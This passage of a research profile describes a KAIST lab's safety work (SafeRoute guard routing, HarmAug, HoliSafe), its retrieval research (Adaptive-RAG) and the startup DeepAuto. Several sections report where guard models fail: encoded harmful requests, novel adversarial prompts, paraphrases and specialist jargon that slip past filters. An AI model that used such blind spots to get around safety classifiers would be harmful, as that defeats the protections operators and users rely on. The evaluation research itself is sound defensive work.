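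The router is a three-layer network that takes as input the small guard's final-layer features for the last input token. The small guard already computes these features to classify the input, and its weights stay frozen, so the router adds very little computation. If the router's score exceeds a threshold, the large guard classifies the input; otherwise, the small guard's classification is used. Features from a separate text encoder led to severe overfitting, and features from earlier layers of the small guard also worked less well.

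A theorem in the paper relates the router's mistakes to the loss of the whole system:

R_adaptive ≤ R_oracle + M √P(router ≠ ideal choice)

Here R is the expected cross-entropy loss, and M is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. If the router chooses wrongly on 4% of inputs, the extra loss is at most 0.2M. Halving that limit requires cutting the error rate to 1%. The bound applies to the loss and does not directly guarantee anything about F1.

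The obvious alternative to SafeRoute is to call the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain, though this uncertainty doesn't show whether the large guard would do better. Routing F1, which measures how well a method picks out the inputs labelled 1, averaged 0.496 for SafeRoute over six benchmarks and 0.347 for the uncertainty rule, although the rule did better on OpenAI Moderation (0.417 against 0.350). With SafeRoute, the system detected harm much more accurately than the small guard alone and about as accurately as the large guard, with less added delay than the other routing methods. On WildGuardMix, SafeRoute fell well short of the Oracle, with a routing F1 of only 0.543.

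Suppose, for illustration, that the small guard uses 1 unit of compute per request and the large guard uses 8. Checking 1,000 requests with the large guard alone takes 8,000 units. If the small guard checks all 1,000 and a router sends 10% of them on to the large guard, the total is 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 units, or 77.5% less. The 100 requests that go through both guards wait longer than they would with the large guard alone.

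Now suppose that the large guard would be right and the small guard wrong on 50 of the 1,000 requests, and that the router sends 40 of these to the large guard among its 100. The system corrects 40 of the small guard's mistakes and misses 10. The other 60 large-guard checks can't help, and some may overturn a correct verdict. The router's precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.53, close to SafeRoute's real score on WildGuardMix.

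The saving depends on how much faster the smaller guard is. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of fifteen guards, gives median times of 20.5 milliseconds for Llama-Guard-3-1B and 63.2 for the 8B version. At those speeds, sending 10% of requests to the large guard would cut total checking time by about 58%.

### Errors that cheaper guards keep

HarmAug's teacher, Llama-Guard-3-8B, misses many harmful answers. Across the benchmarks in *RealGuard* (2026), it caught only 53.6% of them, and its F1 of 65.1% was far below the 81.4% of Roblox Guard 1.0, a newer guard. The student catches some harmful requests that the teacher misses. In an outside test on ToxicChat, reported in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), the released HarmAug guard had a recall of 81.4%, compared with the teacher's 48.9%, but it also flagged more harmless requests (7.2%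 compared with 4.4%). WildGuardMix's own labels probably explain much of the higher recall, since the student trained without synthetic data had also beaten the teacher on ToxicChat.

Both the teacher and the student were poor at detecting harmful requests written in a character code, with AUPRC below 0.5. After further training that included 25 encoded examples, the student's AUPRC on this attack rose above 0.9, while the teacher continued to perform poorly. Updating a small guard takes less compute, but it still depends on someone noticing the new attack.

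Guards in general struggle with unfamiliar requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, and all of them did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data, which would mean that high benchmark scores partly reflect memorization.

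Specialist language causes similar failures. A request for ways to hide "haircuts" in a valuation sounds harmless unless the word is read in its financial sense, a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. Their group at KAIST is separate from Hwang's but used HarmAug's technique for generating harmful requests. On requests, Llama-Guard-3 had an F1 of 71.1%, WildGuard 84.4% and their own ExpGuard 93.3%. Most of ExpGuard's lead came from its specialist training data, without which its score fell to 85.3%. The test examples came from a similar process to the training data, which favours ExpGuard, and experts checked only the financial labels.

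*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that small guard models, including Llama-Guard-3-1B, gave inconsistent scores to paraphrases of the same content. SafeRoute's router uses features from Llama-Guard-3-1B, so it may have the same weakness, although training on paraphrases should help.

Two of the lab's attack studies also concern what a model learns from its training data. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), published at ICLR 2025, found that models given safety training on its varied prompts also resisted other automated attacks. *Silent Branding Attack*, which ML Anthology lists among Hwang's CVPR 2025 papers, gives developers of image generators a reason to check their training images for tampering.

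A router cannot help when both guards are wrong. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that, in one of its tests, Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 66% of the harmful answers and the 1B version missed 51%. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the harmful answers must have got past both guards, and even the Oracle would have let them through.

Newer small guards have also narrowed the gap with larger guards that HarmAug and SafeRoute were designed to close. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports mean F1 scores across seven request benchmarks of 90.9% for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1% for one with four billion. When two guards perform this similarly, routing between them helps less unless they make different mistakes.

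### HoliSafe: images and text together

A harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) give the example of a user standing on a railway track who asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. The same question is safe from a viewpoint above the rail yard, and a text-only filter cannot distinguish the two situations.

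Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, built a dataset around such combinations. Hwang is the last author, and the lab worked with ETRI, a South Korean research institute. Lee and colleagues presented the work in the Findings track of CVPR in June 2026. The dataset covers five cases:

- an unsafe image with unsafe text
- an unsafe image with safe text
- a safe image with unsafe text
- a safe image and safe text that are harmful together
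- a safe image and safe text that are harmless together.

The dataset has 6,689 images, about a third of them synthetic, and 14,246 requests with model answers, which GPT-4o wrote. The test set contains 4,031 of the requests.

They used the rest to train several existing models and added a visual guard module to each. The module averages the model's final-layer features for the image into one vector, and a two-layer network assigns the image to a category of harm or marks it as safe. Training combines the module's classification loss with the usual loss for generating the reference answer. The trained model can refuse a request and name the kind of harm in the image without a separate guard model.

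The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests. SafeLLaVA-7B and VLGuard-7B both start from LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Model | Harmful only together % | Unsafe image only % | Unsafe text only % | Both unsafe % | Mean % | Harmless refused % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 91.2 | 70.9 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 1.6 |
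| VLGuard-7B | 47.9 | 63.7 | 27.8 | 20.2 | 39.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.8 | 41.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| SafeLLaVA-7B | 12.1 | 22.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| SafeQwen-2.5-VL-32B | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The absolute figures depend on the judge, but SafeLLaVA-7B stayed well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-4o was the judge, complying with 15.3% of harmful requests compared with 40.0%. HoliSafe's own models also had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test. On SIUO, an outside benchmark of safe images and text that are harmful together, SafeLLaVA-7B gave safe answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for VLGuard-7B and 21.6% for the original model. About four in ten of SafeLLaVA-7B's answers were still unsafe. The module's training labels describe only the image, so it can't detect this kind of harm by itself, and the gain probably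 comes more from the example answers.

Safety training had little effect on average usefulness. Across four general benchmarks, the mean scores of the six retrained models changed by between −1.2 and +0.3 points. Some individual losses were larger. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the 27-billion-parameter model SafeGem fell from 52.6% to 47.7%. The authors also had to balance safety against needless refusals. In an ablation on SafeLLaVA-7B, adding 10,000 ordinary requests to the training data cut refusals of harmless requests from 1.0% to 0.3%, but raised compliance with harmful ones from 10.4% to 15.4%.

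Other researchers have started to use the dataset, and *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark for detecting unsafe inputs. But a model could do well on much of it by reading the request and ignoring the image, so good scores may be weak evidence that a model understands images. When Barrios and Barrios gave fourteen open models only the text, the best model still ranked a random unsafe example above a random safe one 91.4% of the time, and the median model did so 83.1% of the time. HoliSafe is partly designed this way, since one of its five cases pairs a safe image with openly harmful text.

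## Retrieval research and the company DeepAuto, 2023 to 2026

About a year before SafeRoute, Hwang worked on another router, Adaptive-RAG, which determines how much a language model should look up before it answers. It is meant to reduce wrong answers without unnecessary searching. In the same period, Hwang and other KAIST researchers were building up DeepAuto, a company that sells tools for developing and running AI models.

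### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model that answers from memory can use only what it learned in training, so it often gets rare or recent facts wrong. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever first searches a collection such as Wikipedia for documents related to the question. The model then reads them along with the question. The operator can keep the model current by updating the collection, without changing the model's weights.

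Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, distinguish three ways to answer a question q from a collection D:

- **No retrieval:** the model answers directly, a = LLM(q).
- **One retrieval:** the retriever finds documents d = Retriever(q; D), and the model answers with them, a = LLM(q, d).
- **Repeated retrieval:** at each step i, the retriever finds new documents dᵢ = Retriever(q, cᵢ; D), and the model produces an interim answer aᵢ = LLM(q, dᵢ, cᵢ). The context cᵢ can include earlier documents and interim answers.

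Some questions need the third method because each search depends on the result of the previous one. For one test question, the system has to name the child of the Italian navigator who, sailing for the English, explored the east coast of the continent where César Gaytan was born. It must find Gaytan's birthplace, then the navigator, then the child. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 stopped one step early and answered John Cabot. With repeated retrieval, it correctly answered Sebastian Cabot. But repeated retrieval is slow, and many questions don't need it.

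### How Adaptive-RAG chooses

Adaptive-RAG adds a small language model that reads only the question and assigns it to one of the three methods. The main model and the retriever need no retraining. Hwang was one of five authors, all at KAIST, and the corresponding author was Jong C. Park. They presented the work at NAACL 2024, a language-technology conference.

No existing dataset marked questions by how much retrieval they need, so Jeong and colleagues generated the labels automatically:

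1. Run all three methods on a question whose correct answer is known.
2. Label the question with the simplest method that gets it right. If one retrieval and repeated retrieval both succeed but the model fails from memory, the label is "one retrieval".
3. If all three fail, use the dataset the question came from. Questions from datasets built around single documents get "one retrieval", and questions from datasets built to require several documents get "repeated retrieval".
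4. Train the classifier to predict the label from the question.

SafeRoute's labels also came from running the competing systems and recording which was right. The third step is specific to Adaptive-RAG. Its weakness is that it labels questions by their origin, without evidence that the chosen method would work. The full system still answered questions better with this step, even though a classifier trained only on the outcomes of the three methods matched the outcome-based labels more often (60.3% against 54.5%). Jeong and colleagues suggest that such a classifier never learns from the questions that every method fails.

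### Accuracy and time

They tested the system on 500 questions from each of six datasets. SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain mostly questions that one document can answer, while questions in MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require several. The table gives averages over all six for FLAN-T5-XL, an open model with three billion parameters, and for GPT-3.5. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Times are relative to one retrieval. Adaptive Retrieval is an earlier method that searches only when the question concerns something rarely mentioned.

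| Method | FLAN-T5-XL correct % | Time | GPT-3.5 correct % | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.97 | 0.11 | 44.27 | 0.71 |
| One retrieval | 38.87 | 1.00 | 45.27 | 1.00 |
| Repeated retrieval | 43.70 | 8.81 | 49.70 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive Retrieval | 26.73 | 0.56 | 45.30 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.10 | 3.60 | 48.97 | 1.46 |
| Adaptive-RAG, perfect classifier | 49.90 | 2.11 | 58.57 | 1.03 |

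Adaptive-RAG was slightly less accurate than always using repeated retrieval, by 1.6 points with FLAN-T5-XL and 0.7 with GPT-3.5, but took less than half the time. It was between three and four points more accurate than always retrieving once on both models. It took little extra time to do this with GPT-3.5, but 3.6 times as long with FLAN-T5-XL.

The averages combine datasets with very different results. With FLAN-T5-XL, Adaptive-RAG matched repeated retrieval on MuSiQue (26.0% against 25.8%) but scored nine points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA (46.4% against 55.4%). On Natural Questions, its scores and number of steps were identical to those of single retrieval, so the classifier had apparently assigned every question to single retrieval.

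The classifier was the weak part. It recognised only 31% of the questions that the model could answer from memory, and about two-thirds of those in each of the other groups. Unnecessary retrieval slows the system, because an answer took 0.35 seconds with no retrieval, 3.08 with one and 27.18 with repeated retrieval. The classifier sent 38% of questions to repeated retrieval, and at those speeds they account for about 86% of the total time. Increasing the classifier from 60 million parameters to 770 million raised the system's F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, only from 45.8 to 46.9.

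All six datasets also supplied training questions for the classifier, so it may have partly learned to recognise each dataset's style. The results don't show how well it would sort questions from real users.

### What it does for factual reliability

Adaptive-RAG reduces the computation needed to get correct answers, but it does not verify them. The classifier selects a method before the model answers, and no later step checks whether the documents are accurate or support the answer. The system also has no option to decline. When all three methods fail on a training question, the question is still labeled with one of them. Even with GPT-3.5, about half of the final answers were wrong by the test's measure.

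More retrieval can also introduce errors. A perfect classifier would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 49.7% with repeated retrieval to 58.6%, so for at least 8.9% of the questions, a simpler method was right and repeated retrieval was wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Google from memory when asked which company had changed its logo to a flat, sans-serif design. It answered Microsoft after the earlier Adaptive Retrieval method fetched documents that discussed Microsoft.

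These 2024 results come from models that are now old. A stronger model can answer more questions from memory, so a developer would need to make new labels after changing models. Many current systems are agents in which the model itself, rather than a separate classifier, decides when to call a search tool. Hwang's lab has moved in this direction too, and ML Anthology lists its NeurIPS 2025 paper on distilling agents that use retrieval and code tools into small models.

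### DeepAuto

Hwang, who had previously co-founded another AI startup, founded DeepAuto with researchers from KAIST's graduate school of AI. In November 2023, Naver D2SF, the startup investment arm of the South Korean internet company Naver, announced that it had invested in DeepAuto. Asia Business Daily's *Naver D2SF Makes New Investment in AI Startup 'DeepAuto' for AI Development* called this the company's first institutional investment and named Hwang as chief executive. The article did not give the size of the investment.

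DeepAuto's first product, AutoMLOps, was meant to automate adopting an AI model, from preparing data and choosing a model to training, testing and deploying it. The company said that in internal tests the product searched for and trained models much faster than comparable products from Google and Microsoft, and that it matched existing products at far lower cost. WOWTALE's *Korean AI Startup DeepAuto Secures Naver D2SF Funding for AutoMLOps Advancements* repeated the speed claim, but neither report gave figures. The named partners were Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology, the advertising company Cheil Worldwide and StradVision, which makes vision software for cars. DeepAuto had also won a place in Deep Tech TIPS, a South Korean startup support programme, and planned to begin in 2024 with a tool for reducing the cost of graphics cards.

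By early 2026 the company described its business in terms of agents. *Build Enterprise Agentic Superintelligence with Agentic AI*, an apparent copy of its homepage, advertises two products. AgentBuilder automates model selection, training, deployment and optimisation, much as AutoMLOps was meant to. ScaleServe is meant to reduce operating costs. The page also offers customers a system that runs on open models and on their own computers. Hwang still listed DeepAuto alongside KAIST as an affiliation on papers published in 2025.

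### How the lab's papers reach the company

Two papers from 2025 show how closely the lab and the company work together. AutoML-Agent has three authors, who all list DeepAuto as an affiliation, and Hwang also lists KAIST. The paper on hierarchically pruned attention has five authors from KAIST, three from DeepAuto's team for running language models and one from the university POSTECH. Hwang again lists both KAIST and DeepAuto. Wonyong Jeong, a DeepAuto author on both papers, had published with Hwang since at least 2020, and their earlier work includes a 2021 paper on searching for neural networks suited to a given task.

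*AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) uses a group of language-model agents to turn a written request into a working machine-learning model. One agent converts the request into a structured description, and a manager agent uses retrieved documents to draw up several plans. Other agents break each plan into data and modelling tasks and estimate its results by prompting, without training any models yet. The manager picks the best plan, and another agent writes and debugs the code, with checks along the way.

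The tests covered seven kinds of task and fourteen datasets of images, text, tables, graphs and time series. According to Trirat and colleagues, AutoML-Agent matched or outperformed SELA, a method that trains candidate models during its search, and was eight times faster. They also say that AutoML-Agent's planning and checking take considerable time and compute, and that its language model may write incorrect code that needs many retries. *MLZero*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper on another multi-agent system, reports a 92% success rate on its own benchmark of 25 harder tasks.

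The second paper, *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), speeds up attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. With T tokens, the number of comparisons grows as T², so long documents take a lot of computation. The method uses the fact that nearby tokens tend to get similar attention scores. For each token, it divides the text into k chunks, halves every chunk, scores only the middle token of each half and keeps the k best halves. It repeats this until each remaining piece is a single token, then computes attention over those k tokens alone. With 32,768 tokens and k = 512, this takes six rounds of 1,024 scores for each token, or 6,144 scores instead of 32,768. The total work grows as T log T.

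The method needs no retraining, but it can miss a relevant token whose neighbours score poorly. Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if nearby scores are similar, the half with the higher-scoring middle token is more likely to contain the best token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of its original performance on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. With 32,000 tokens of context, the model read the input about 2.7 times faster than with FlashAttention, a standard fast implementation, and attention was 16.5 times faster when the model wrote the answer. Moving less-used data to ordinary memory also extended the context that one consumer graphics card could handle from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

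DeepAuto uses this research in its software. On its page *ChatGPT Has a Limited Memory Capacity!*, the company presents pruned attention as part of its system for running language models and claims that the system at least doubles overall throughput compared with FlashAttention. DeepAuto also distributes the method as a software package, *HiP Attention*, and claims that a later version can handle three million tokens on one 48 GB graphics card. The package is free for non-commercial use, and each release becomes free for commercial use after two years.

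The link between AutoML-Agent and AgentBuilder is less certain. They do similar work, but AgentBuilder's product description doesn't name the research behind it. There is no evidence that any DeepAuto product uses the lab's safety research. The company's product descriptions mention data security and private infrastructure, but not guard models, routers for harmful requests or adversarial training.

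### The lab's present balance of subjects

The lab's recent papers are closer to the company's business than to safety. ML Anthology lists 22 papers by Hwang for 2025 and the first part of 2026, grouped below by the main subject of their titles.

| Subject | Papers | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | 14% | HarmAug, *Silent Branding Attack* |
| Agents and automated research | 4 | 18% | AutoML-Agent, *Paper2Code* |
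| Efficiency | 4 | 18% | Pruned attention, *Delta Attention* |
| Generative modelling | 4 | 18% | *Frame Guidance*, *Continuous Diffusion Model for Language Modeling* |
| Other | 7 | 32% | *Mol-Llama*, *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* |

All three safety papers are from 2025. Counting *FedSVD*, a paper on private training across several devices, as a safety paper would raise the safety share to 18%. The list leaves out some venues, so it lacks SafeRoute, HoliSafe and an unknown number of papers on other subjects.

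Safety was a similarly small part of the group's work when the lab was publishing on adversarial examples. Four of the 24 distinct papers listed for 2021 (17%) concern defence against attacks.
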